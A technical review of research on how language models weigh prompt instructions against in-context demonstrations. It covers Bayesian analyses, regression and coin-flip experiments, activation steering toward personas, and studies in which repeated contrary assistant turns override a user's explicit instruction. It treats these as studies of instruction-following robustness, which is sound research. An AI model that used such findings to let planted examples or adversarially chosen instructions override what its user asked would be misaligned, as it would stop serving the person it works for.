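After nine demonstrations, the evidence favors addition over each rival by 2⁹, or 512 to 1. A minus sign that counts once multiplies subtraction's odds relative to addition by 4.5, which hardly matters. Three wrong symbols that appear three times each multiply every rival's odds by 4.5³, or about 91. A minus sign that counts nine times multiplies subtraction's odds by 4.5⁹, or about 757,000.

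The top and bottom rows describe the same prompt. A predictor puts almost all its probability on addition if it treats the nine minus signs as one decision by the writer, but on subtraction if it treats them as nine independent reports. Varying wrong symbols are harder to overcome than a consistent one if copies count once and separately chosen symbols count every time, but the consistent symbol is much harder if every occurrence counts. Tong and colleagues' ranking of the formats therefore depends on their assumption about copies.

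Varying symbols do fairly well in this example because each supports a different rival, so any one rival gets help from only a third of them. That help works out at 1.65 to 1 per demonstration (the cube root of 4.5), which is less than the 2 to 1 in favour of addition. A simpler condition for convergence in the follow-up compares the full strength of every instruction with the evidence from the demonstrations. Since 4.5 is greater than 2, that condition gives no guarantee here, even though addition wins.

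Stronger symbols reverse the result. Three wrong symbols outweigh demonstrations that each favour addition by 2 to 1 if each symbol favours its own operation by more than 8 to 1. If each symbol favours its operation by 64 to 1, the figure used earlier for the minus sign, the probability of addition is about 0.07% after nine demonstrations and keeps falling as more are added.

A set of instructions can also do more harm if they all share the same wrong meaning. In the worst case, each demonstration uses a different phrase for subtraction, such as "minus", "subtract", "take away" or "less". Because no phrase repeats, even a predictor that ignores copies counts each one as new evidence for the same rival. At 4.5 to 1 per phrase, this gives the bottom row of the table. A predictor that treated all the phrases as one writer's mistake would count them only once.

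Instructions that are merely unreliable are much less of a problem. If someone drew the symbols at random from those that accompany addition, 40% would be wrong. On average, each symbol would still favour addition over any given rival by about 2 to 1, as much as a demonstration does. Nine random draws would all be wrong in about one prompt in 3,800. Wrong instructions build up only when something selects them, such as an adversarial search or a faulty data pipeline.

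### Whether a model counts copies once

Tong and colleagues tested their assumption about copies on small transformers trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. Every demonstration was 0, 0 → 0, which fits all three operations, so only the instructions could identify the task. Each prompt contained N instructions, made up of K distinct ones that each appeared N/K times.

They trained models on three kinds of prompt: one instruction copied into every position, a separately drawn instruction in every position, and a mixture in which K varied. They then measured how much the log-odds of the subtraction answer shifted when the instructions pointed to subtraction instead of addition, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. They fitted a straight line to see how this shift depended on N and K. The table gives the slopes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

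| Training prompts | Per displayed instruction (N) | Per distinct instruction (K) |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction, copied | −0.0002 (−0.0008 to 0.0004) | 0.00003 (0.00000 to 0.00006) |
| Mixture | 0.0012 (−0.0011 to 0.0035) | 0.0003 (0.0002 to 0.0004) |
| Separate instructions | −0.0017 (−0.0070 to 0.0038) | 0.0012 (0.0010 to 0.0015) |

Models trained on the mixture responded to the number of distinct instructions but showed no detectable response to the number of copies. Tong and colleagues take this as support for counting a copied instruction once, and as a sign that transformers learn how to count instructions from patterns in their training data.

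The support is weak. In this set-up, an instruction favours its own task over a given rival 0.65 to 0.175, so for an ideal predictor trained on the mixture, the shift should grow by about 2.6 per distinct instruction. The measured slope is about 8,000 times smaller. The models may have responded to the first instruction and barely to the rest. The interval for copies in the same row also includes an effect ten times as large as that of distinct instructions, so the experiment can't rule out that copies matter more.

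The last row is a bigger problem because the trained models didn't learn the counting rule that their training data called for. In that data, two identical instructions were independent draws that happened to match, so an ideal predictor would count every occurrence. Its slope would be about 2.6 for N and zero for K. The trained models showed a small effect of K and no detectable effect of N, so they are a poor guide to what a large language model does.

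*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) sets up a test of how existing language models treat repeated evidence. The test uses several reports from the same source, at four levels of dependence, with an exact Bayesian answer for each. The paper also cites an account in which repeating identical evidence can improve weaker models and harm stronger ones. If that holds for instructions too, a copied minus sign will count more times in some models than in others.

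### Changing the operator in a large model

Tong and colleagues also compared consistent and varying wrong instructions in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model. The task was adding three-digit numbers, with 1 to 50 demonstrations whose outputs were always sums. Every demonstration had a plus sign in one condition and a multiplication sign in another (labelled "prompt 5" in the paper, but format 4 in its list). In a third condition, each demonstration had a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random.

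The model's sensitivity stayed near zero with plus signs. It started high and gradually faded with the multiplication sign throughout. It remained irregular with varying signs, with large spikes even after many demonstrations. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern with larger swings. Tong and colleagues expected this order across the three conditions, but the experiment has several limits.

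The original paper's main text describes the measurement as how much the model's output scores would shift under a tiny change to the instruction tokens, and reports that this shift grew in size, with varying signs, as demonstrations were added. The original's appendix and the follow-up instead describe it as the change in the log-probability of each correct digit when the prompt gains one more demonstration. The follow-up drops the claim that sensitivity grew and reports only that it stayed irregular.

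Neither quantity measures accuracy, so Nguyen and colleagues cite the original as a study of sensitivity to the template. A model could look perfectly stable on either measure and still be wrong every time, like the subtracter that always answered −1.

The log-probabilities are more informative. Tong and colleagues describe plots in which the model's confidence in the correct digits recovered as demonstrations were added under a consistent multiplication sign, but stayed low and unstable under varying signs. This is fairly good evidence that a consistent wrong operator misleads this model less as demonstrations accumulate. But the researchers don't report how often the model answered correctly or what its wrong answers were, so its errors could have been products, differences or something else.

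The test also used a single query, whose answer was always 1345, so a spike at a certain number of demonstrations might reflect something peculiar to that sum. It's also unclear which operator the query had. The follow-up says that only the operators in the demonstrations varied, while the original says that *all* the plus signs became multiplication signs. If the query kept its plus sign, 1345 was also the correct answer under its own operator, so giving it was hardly an override.

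Even so, the results suggest that identical copies in a row count for less than separately chosen signs. In the four-operation example, a consistent wrong symbol would be harder to overcome than a varying one for a predictor that counted every occurrence, but it was easier for Qwen.

The varying condition is harder to explain. It had only three different signs, so each appeared about 17 times in a prompt with 50 demonstrations. A predictor that counted each different sign once would have recovered almost as quickly as it did with the consistent sign, as in the second row of the example. Perhaps Qwen does count repeats when other signs come between them. Or perhaps signs that keep changing for no apparent reason make the model less sure that the lines share a rule, and the problem is confusion rather than a build-up of evidence for a wrong task. Giving each demonstration a different phrase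 for subtraction would help distinguish these explanations. If misleading evidence builds up, the model should become steadily more confident that the answer is the difference between the two numbers, whereas a confused model should not particularly favor that answer.

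## Whether models weigh template and examples as the theory assumes

The guarantees for a shared instruction apply to an ideal predictor, which gives the template the right weight and revises that weight correctly with each demonstration. The minus-sign prompt is a poor test of whether real models do the same, because nobody knows how strongly a minus sign should favour subtraction. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks for which they could calculate the right weight.

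### Counting a description in demonstrations

They treat a description as a prior over tasks. In their regression problems, a task is a list of d unknown coefficients, and the description supplies a guess, m, at that list. Its specificity, c, is the precision of the guess (one divided by its variance), on a scale where one demonstration has a precision of 1. With probability 1 − p, where p is its reliability, the description belongs to some other task, and m has nothing to do with the coefficients. The prior is then a mixture:

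p · (tasks close to m) + (1 − p) · (tasks in general)

They measure a description's value by the number of demonstrations it replaces. If a description and 3 demonstrations give the same error as 13 demonstrations alone, the description replaces 10.

With five coefficients, each with a variance of 10, raising a description's specificity from c = 1 to c = 100 increases its worth from 5.9 to 105.9 demonstrations if it is certain to apply. If there is a 10% chance that it describes another task, its worth increases only from 4.1 to 4.7 demonstrations.

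The small chance of error costs so much because, without demonstrations, nothing distinguishes a right description from a wrong one. The ideal predictor has to hedge every time, by using 0.9m instead of m. Its expected squared error per coefficient is

10 · (1 − p²) + p² / c

compared with 10 if it has no description. At p = 0.9 the first term is 1.9, however specific the description is. Raising c from 1 to 100 lowers the total from 2.71 to 1.91, and no description can bring it below 1.9. A predictor without a description reaches 1.9 after a handful of demonstrations, so the description can't be worth more than that handful. When little is known about the coefficients beforehand, the cap is close to p²d, or about 4, because each of the first five demonstrations settles roughly one of the five unknowns.

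Demonstrations lift this cap, and the worth of the c = 100 description eventually approaches 89.9.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers on these regression problems, with descriptions that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Without demonstrations, each network weighted the description roughly according to how reliable descriptions had been in its training data, even when the test descriptions were more or less reliable. With c = 10 and one test description in ten wrong, networks trained only on correct descriptions made worse predictions with the description than without it from six demonstrations onwards. In the same test, networks trained on descriptions that were wrong 1% of the time benefited from the description at every number of demonstrations. A model may therefore need some wrong instructions in its training data before it checks an instruction against the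 examples.

### A description that is 200 out

The tests of language models used a simpler task. Each prompt listed a few whole numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60, and the model had to predict the next one. Some prompts also described where the distribution's mean was likely to be, for example around 510 with a standard deviation of 10. Such a description is as precise as 60²/10², or 36, demonstrations, so c = 36. If it is certain to apply, the ideal prediction is

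(c · m + N · ȳ) / (c + N)

where m is the mean in the description and ȳ is the average of the N demonstrations.

Suppose the description is misleading and its mean m is 200 away from the demonstrations' average ȳ. After N demonstrations, the description shifts the prediction by 200c/(c + N). At c = 36, the shift is 195 after one demonstration, 100 after 36, 20 after 324 and 2 after 3,564. Later tenfold reductions each take about ten times as many demonstrations, whereas under exponential decay they would always take the same number of extra ones. The exponential bound doesn't apply because it assumes finitely many tasks, such as adding and subtracting, which have no compromise between them. Here the predictor can settle on any value between m and ȳ.

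The result is very different if the predictor allows for a wrong description. Nguyen and colleagues' prompts warned that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it was, the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. A single demonstration 200 away from m has a probability of about 0.00003 if the description applies, because it is more than three standard deviations out, and about 1 in 900 if it doesn't. The demonstration is therefore 38 times as likely if the description is wrong, which lowers the probability that the description applies from 0.9 to about 0.19. Four demonstrations that average 200 away reduce it to about 2 in 10 million.

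The table shows how far the description shifts the ideal prediction in each case.

| Demonstrations | 200 away, certain to apply | 200 away, 10% chance of being wrong | 100 away, 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 37 | 91 |
| 2 | 189 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 4 | 180 | under 0.001 | 37 |
| 9 | 160 | under 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

A description that is off by only 100 takes more demonstrations to override. One demonstration at that distance raises the probability that the description applies from 90% to 93%, because a number less than two standard deviations from m is more likely under the description than under an alternative spread over 900 numbers. After four demonstrations, the probability falls to 41%.

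So whether the predictor allows for the possibility that the description is wrong matters more than the number of demonstrations. If it does, a misleading description can lose its influence almost at once; otherwise, the influence can last for hundreds of demonstrations.

### Six language models, with and without reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues gave 200 of these tasks to six models. They ran five of the models twice, once with reasoning, which let the model write out its working before answering, and once without it. They could run the sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, only with reasoning. The table gives the median worth of the c = 36 description across prompts with one, two and four demonstrations.

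| Predictor | Certain to apply, no reasoning | Certain to apply, reasoning | Wrong one time in ten, no reasoning | Wrong one time in ten, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 28 | – | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34* | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24* | – | – |
| Ideal | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

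The asterisks mark two models that stopped improving after about 32 plain demonstrations, partly because they made mistakes when averaging long lists. Their error never got as low with demonstrations as it did with the description, so the worth given for them comes from the ideal predictor's learning curve instead of their own.

Without reasoning, every model benefited less than a third as much as the ideal predictor from a description that was certain to apply. With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost exactly as the ideal predictor would. Their typical error was within 0.3 of the ideal predictor's 9.4, while GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 without reasoning were off by 14 to 19.

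A model could also do well here by relying on the description, since a more specific description has a more accurate mean. To rule this out, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate means but stated the precision in the prompt as c = 4. The ideal worth fell from 34.6 to 13.7, and the worth for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14. These models evidently used the stated precision.

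The unreliable descriptions are closer to the problem of a misleading template. An ideal predictor benefits from them as much as from 5.0 demonstrations, but one that keeps the probability of relevance at 0.9, whatever the demonstrations show, benefits only as much as from 0.3. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from detecting when a description conflicts with the demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 did this about as well as possible when they could reason, and hardly at all when they couldn't. Haiku 5.5 did it less well, mainly when the description was wrong.

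Using descriptions poorly can also protect a model from wrong ones. In a separate run, six open models without reasoning received wrong c = 36 descriptions with no warning that they might be wrong. After four demonstrations, their typical errors were between 35 and 64, while the ideal formula, which treats the description as correct, had an error of 124. A model that follows the formula closely, as several did with reasoning, would presumably make a similar error. Using instructions more accurately helps with a misleading one only if the model also accounts for the chance that it is wrong.

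### When the prompt leaves the alternative open

Few real prompts include the probability that their own instructions are wrong, and even fewer specify what would be true in that case. Nguyen and colleagues tested a warning that gave a 50% chance of error but described the mean in that case only as "unknown".

Most of the models with reasoning then stopped using the demonstrations to judge the description. In 89% of GPT-6 Sol's replies and all of Gemma's, the answer was within 2 of what a predictor would give if it kept the probability of relevance at 50%. One measure of this is how much a model's reliance on the description changes when the ideal probability of relevance changes by one unit. An ideal predictor scores 1, but GPT-6 Sol scored 0.01, Haiku 5.5 scored 0.22 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.30. When the warning gave the range 100 to 999 as the alternative, their scores rose to 0.96, 0.98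 and 0.99.

Keeping the probability at 50% would cause large errors if the description were badly misleading. With four demonstrations and a c = 36 description that is off by 200, the prediction would still be shifted by 90, while an ideal predictor given a 50% warning would have almost no shift. But all the descriptions in the open-ended test were relevant, so the demonstrations never contradicted them that strongly, and these models might well abandon a description that was obviously wrong. The vague warning also doesn't determine a single right answer, because the ideal calculation needs some distribution for the alternative.

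Informal wording caused a different problem. Haiku 5.5 with reasoning handled "an earlier estimate" with a "standard error" almost perfectly in the replies that included reasoning. When the description gave the mean with a plus-or-minus sign, 91% of the replies with reasoning repeated that mean. At c = 1 with four demonstrations, the description should get a weight of 0.20, but Haiku gave it 0.93. "Plus or minus 60" is ambiguous about the kind of uncertainty, so repeating the mean isn't clearly an error. Still, the result suggests that a model can weigh an instruction well in a statistics problem and follow an ordinary instruction too closely.

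A test with verbal descriptions gave a better result. Models sorted messages into two folders by one of 60 possible rules, each based on two properties, such as whether the message asks for payment. A note narrowed the choice to two rules but had a 50% chance of being wrong, and the prompt explained that if it was wrong, all 60 rules were equally likely. After four sorted messages, the note helps an ideal predictor as much as 5.0 more sorted messages would. The figure was 4.9 for Haiku 5.5 and 5.1 for GPT-6 Sol with reasoning, but 2.7 for GPT-6 Sol without it. So these models can weigh a verbal instruction against examples, at least when the prompt sets out the alternatives.

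### Coin flips against a stated bias

Stated information also had little effect in earlier experiments without a reasoning step. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told small open models that a coin lands on heads a given percentage of the time, then measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next flip. Models without instruction tuning assigned heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

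Actual flips in the prompt had more effect. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 didn't close the gap entirely. Gupta and colleagues conclude that evidence in the prompt outweighs an explicit statement of the bias. In the models without instruction tuning, the statement had almost no effect even before any flips, so the flips had little to outweigh.

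They then compared the models with a Bayesian calculation that keeps a running count of heads and tails, including some imaginary flips to represent the prior. The ordinary version didn't fit, but one that multiplied the old counts by a discount factor before adding each new flip fitted much better, with factors from 0.31 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This kind of forgetting would affect an override in two ways. First, it limits the combined weight of all past flips to 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the discount factor. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a factor of 0.88, the limit is about eight flips, however long the prompt. Second, it shrinks the prior by the same factor with each flip, so after 36 flips only 1% of the prior's original weight is left. If instructions behaved like this prior, one stated at the top of a prompt would fade exponentially, while an operator in every line, or in the query itself,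 would not fade.

There is good reason not to apply these factors elsewhere, though, because Gupta and colleagues fitted them to sequences in which the coin changed halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. Discounting old flips makes sense when the coin may change, and a model might discount less when its demonstrations are consistent. Gupta and colleagues also say they are claiming only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are Bayesian internally.

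*BayesBench* (2026) used coins with a constant bias and showed each model 100 flips, one per turn. The ideal estimate of the chance of heads is (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far). The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of that overconfidence may come from asking the models to predict the next flip. The best single guess for a coin with 75% heads is heads every time, so a model that is choosing an answer rather than reporting a probability would look overconfident. Whether examples override a template depends on the answer the model chooses.

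### Predictions that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a contradiction in the models' predictions instead of fitting a curve to them. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. Now let it invent 25 more flips first and then make a prediction. The invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction. Formally, for any outcome z and any k,

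p(Z_{n+1} = z | first n flips) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | first n flips)

This is the martingale property. Any Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the data as irrelevant must satisfy it, so a model that clearly violates it cannot be such a predictor, whatever its prior.

Most models passed with 50 real flips and 25 invented ones, GPT-4 being the main exception. Violations became more common with 100 invented flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a normal distribution. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about symptoms and disease. A separate test found that the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than it should. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

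That conclusion is sound for exact Bayesian inference on data whose order doesn't matter, which is what the log-odds formula assumes about demonstrations. It is less relevant to whether a model overrides a template. As Falck and colleagues point out, small errors can compound when the model invents the data. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Demonstrations written by a person don't feed the model's mistakes back into the prompt. The slow decline in uncertainty matters more here, because it suggests that demonstrations add up to less than they should.

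Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the violations but ask how much they cost. They show that if a Bayesian predictor B describes the data correctly, the extra log-loss of a model Q is

Σₜ KL(bₜ ‖ qₜ)

where bₜ and qₜ are the two predictions at step t. A model can therefore fail the consistency tests and still predict nearly as well as B. After 256 random binary symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter one. A fair coin flip carries 1 bit, so these are small costs. (Before scoring, they mixed in a 1% share of uniform guessing, which guards against very large losses.)

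Even when average loss is small, reordering the examples could change a model's answers. Chlon and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictions can vary between different orders of the same examples. At 0.020 bits, that limit allows a typical difference of about 17 percentage points. The real difference may be much smaller, but 17 points would be enough to change the answer to any query that was close to a tie. Their sequences also had no instruction that conflicted with the data, so low loss on them is weak evidence about how models handle prompts like the minus-sign one.

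### Steering a model as a change of prior

The log-odds formula assumes that the template adds a fixed amount, separate from the evidence that the demonstrations contribute. Bigelow and colleagues tested a similar claim with a method called activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They propose that steering changes the model's prior, while demonstrations supply evidence:

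log-odds of the target behaviour = b + k · s + γN^(1−a)

Here s is the strength of the steering and k is its effect per unit. As before, b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and a is how much the evidence's growth slows. If this is right, steering should shift the learning curve left or right without changing its shape.

To test this, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The steering vector came from the difference between the model's average activations with matching and non-matching answers. The curves shifted much as the formula predicts. Across five personas, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit, and predicted and measured tipping points correlated at 0.97.

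They also tested flipped labels, exchanging "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed far more examples than it did for the personas, as a strong prior in favour of the labels' ordinary meanings would produce. The result also counts against the view that label words are fixed anchors, since the same formula describes both cases and the model eventually switched to the new labels.

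This is the most direct support for separate, additive contributions from a prior and from demonstrations. But Bigelow and colleagues varied a steering vector inside the model, not the wording of a template, so the result applies to templates only if an instruction also acts as a fixed shift. Even steering stops acting as a fixed shift beyond a certain strength, where the model's answers fall to chance.

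The slower growth of evidence also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The odds of the wrong task still shrink towards zero, but in proportion to exp(−γN^(1−a)) instead of exponentially in N. In the 64-to-1 example, where the first demonstration favours addition 2 to 1, the ideal predictor assigns at least 95% probability to addition after 11 demonstrations, compared with 106 when a = 0.5.

### A Bayesian curve and a Bayesian calculation

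A close fit doesn't show that a model carries out the calculation behind the curve. Bigelow and colleagues estimated four parameters for each data set, and a flexible S-shaped curve can fit many processes in which one behaviour gradually replaces another. They held out steering strengths but not numbers of demonstrations, so the fitting data already included how behaviour changed with the number of demonstrations at other strengths. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts, which can change smoothly even if the model switches abruptly at different points on individual prompts, so the average isn't a reliable guide to a single prompt.

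Simple rules can also match Bayesian predictions. Chlon and colleagues compared Qwen with a rule that predicts each symbol only from its frequency so far. After a long sequence, this rule and the Bayesian one give nearly the same predictions, so a close fit to either is weak evidence of which one Qwen resembles. On short sequences they differ, because the frequency rule gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. Qwen was closer to the Bayesian predictions on short sequences, which is better evidence of Bayesian behavior than a good fit on long ones.

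Nguyen and colleagues' control is stronger still because it changes only one quantity in the prompt. A model that relies on the description out of habit wouldn't respond correctly to a change in the description's stated precision, but several models with reasoning did. However, they wrote out their working first. Opus 4.6 averaged about 600 reasoning tokens per reply, which is plenty to apply a textbook formula. The result shows that these models can weigh an instruction against examples when they treat the prompt as a statistics problem. It doesn't support the original claim that next-token training makes a model do this implicitly whenever it reads a list of examples.

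The runs without reasoning are the better test of that claim, and they give it little support. With c = 36 and four demonstrations, Nguyen and colleagues compared each of Opus 4.6's answers with five possible rules: the ideal weighting, the ideal weighting with the two precisions swapped, counting the description as one extra demonstration, repeating the description's mean, and averaging the demonstrations alone. Of the answers they could classify clearly, 77% fitted none of the five. The answers improved when the model had a description, so it was using the information, but not in the proportions the theory predicts. For a model answering without reasoning, we therefore can't use the ideal predictor's rate of decay to estimate how many demonstrations it will take to override a template.

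## Whether more examples or larger models remove the failure

Only experiments can show how many demonstrations a real model needs to override a template, and whether a larger model needs fewer. The early experiments used flipped labels, so the demonstrations contradicted a model's prior knowledge of words such as "positive". In later experiments, the demonstrations contradicted an explicit instruction, which is closer to the minus-sign prompt.

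### Flipped labels in larger models and longer prompts

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that only the largest models followed flipped labels, while smaller ones kept to the words' ordinary meanings. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) added more examples to the prompt instead, and found that hundreds of them could overcome some of the preferences models had from pretraining.

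Krishna Kumar's models were small and saw at most eight demonstrations, but Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that even an 8-billion-parameter model can adopt flipped labels if the prompt is long enough. In all these experiments, the main obstacle was what the model had already learned, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of a wrong instruction.

Larger models may follow flipped labels more readily because they use a broader set of features in the prompt, an explanation that *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites from Shi and colleagues (2024). They would then presumably also pick up more misleading features.

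An early test of instructions fits that idea. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which the prompt contained a repeating pattern and an instruction to break it. Every model did poorly, and up to a point, larger models followed the instruction less often. In most model families, the smallest version got some answers right, perhaps because it was worse at noticing the pattern, while nearly all the larger versions got none. The exceptions were GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 with further training.

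### An instruction against up to 50 contrary turns

Camassa and Shiller ran a more direct test on 13 newer models. The user's first message told the model, for example, to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". In the next N turns, which were prewritten, the assistant answered factual questions with "EU" instead. The model then had to answer one more question. They tried twelve values of N from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each.

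Five versions of the test used fixed phrases like these. Another eight used tasks, such as translating each question into Russian after translating into French in earlier turns, or writing JavaScript after writing Python. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all values of N, and the smallest N at which it did so at most half the time.

| Model | Fixed phrases: followed instruction | Turns to reach 50% | Tasks: followed instruction | Turns to reach 50% |
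|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
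| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed phrases, nine of the 13 models had dropped to 50% or below by the third contrary turn, four of them after a single turn. (The paper's text implies seven models, not nine, which doesn't match its table. It also gives GPT-5.2 a score of 17% in one place and 10% in another.) On the tasks, every model dropped to 50% or below within 43 turns. So repeated examples can override a clear instruction, and in most of these models they do it quickly.

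These turn counts don't carry over directly to the minus-sign prompt, because sums written by a user are evidence of what the user wants, while earlier replies from the assistant are evidence of what it tends to do, which may be to disobey. A model that only predicts how the transcript continues should follow the pattern in both cases, but a helpful one might follow the sums and ignore the bad replies.

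Still, the user in these conversations never objects, which is some evidence that the replies are acceptable. In one conversation, after 43 translations into French without an objection, Hermes-4, running with reasoning, concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and it answered in French.

### Why fixed phrases give way sooner

GPT-5.2 reached the 50% mark after one turn with fixed phrases but after 43 turns with tasks. Task inference doesn't obviously predict this gap, because one French translation contradicts an instruction to translate into Russian as clearly as one "EU" contradicts an instruction to answer "USA".

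Copying is a better explanation. A model that tends to repeat earlier answers can repeat "EU" word for word, but it can't reuse an earlier French sentence as the translation of a new question. Camassa and Shiller checked this with two further tests on three models. In one, the instruction was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", and all the earlier turns answered "economics". The models abandoned the instruction about as easily as they had with fixed phrases, although following it required reading the question. In the other, the instruction was to write a few sentences on one topic, and the earlier turns contained varied sentences on another. The models followed the instruction at least as well as they had on the tasks. Varied earlier answers therefore seem to make models more likely to keep following the instruction, whether or not they have to think about the question.

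As with the tasks, a model can't reach the answer 13 in the minus-sign prompt by copying, because the prompt's outputs are all different and none of its text contains 13. Such a prompt probably needs more demonstrations than the rapid collapses with fixed phrases suggest.

### Size, training and content

Size explains little of the variation between models. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the instruction slightly less often than the 30-billion one. The larger Gemma model did worse than the smaller one with fixed phrases and slightly better on the tasks. Hermes-4 has as many parameters as the two Llama models, but it scored 2% with fixed phrases, while they scored 89% and 99%. Scores on GPQA and on an instruction-following benchmark didn't predict the results with fixed phrases either. On the tasks, both correlations were positive (0.35 and 0.55), but with only 13 models neither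 was statistically significant.

Training mattered more in OLMo 3.1, the one model that Camassa and Shiller could test at each stage of training. After supervised training on example replies, it followed the instruction 4% of the time with fixed phrases and 4% with tasks. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, raised these rates to 11% and 22%, respectively. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise them further. The two models tested with reasoning also followed the instruction much more often when they reasoned.

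What the instruction asked for could matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when it asked for a statement in line with the model's training, such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of the time when it asked for the opposite, so its overall rate of 49% describes neither case well. The gap was far smaller for most of the other models and averaged 12 points across all 13. The log-odds formula accounts for this gap because the prior and the instruction are separate terms that can reinforce or oppose each other.

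### A single contrary sentence

Goworek and Dubossarsky found that one sentence can be enough to undo an instruction that redefines a word. For example, a model might be told to read "letter" as "mouse" and then have to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray …". Averaged over their word pairs, such an instruction raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

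Two kinds of added sentence reversed this preference. One used "mouse" where "letter" belonged, which implies the opposite redefinition. The other was an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs. A sentence that followed the instruction by using "letter" for the animal had almost no effect.

Without the instruction, the same sentences had little effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model's output depends on how the sentence relates to the instruction, not on either alone. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the model was repeating a word it had just seen, as language models tend to do. Both sentences that caused a reversal contained "mouse", which then became more likely.

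Measuring changes in probability could also hide an effect, because without the instruction the probability of "letter" was already close to zero. A fall from 0.5% to 0.01% would hardly show on a chart, but it is a fifty-fold change in the odds, enough to take a probability of 50% down to about 2%. A sentence that always changed the odds by the same factor could therefore seem to matter only when an instruction came first. The experiment does test an instruction that conflicts with an example of usage, but it covers one model, and the examples weren't input–output pairs.

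### Correct examples that lower accuracy

If models sometimes follow examples too readily, adding more isn't always safe, even when the examples are correct. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 labelled film-review sentences with a correct instruction to classify sentiment, so the template and the demonstrations agreed. They then replaced some of the sentences with negated versions and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", labelled negative.

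With all 32 sentences replaced, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", lowered accuracy much less, so the models weren't simply failing to identify the task. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, and the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed.

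A prompt full of negated sentences fits both the rule of judging the whole sentence's sentiment and the rule of reversing the adjective's. More examples of the same kind can't distinguish these rules, which give opposite answers for an ordinary review. Adding a few unaltered sentences should distinguish them, and to some extent this helped. The order of the examples wouldn't affect an ideal predictor, but Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% with four unaltered sentences scattered through the prompt and 58.1% with four at the start, far from the query.

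On hard logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight worked examples and shuffled their premises. Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.8% with clean examples and 51.9% with altered ones, slightly below its 53.0% with no examples. Even clean examples didn't always help a strong model. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no examples and 85.9% with clean ones.

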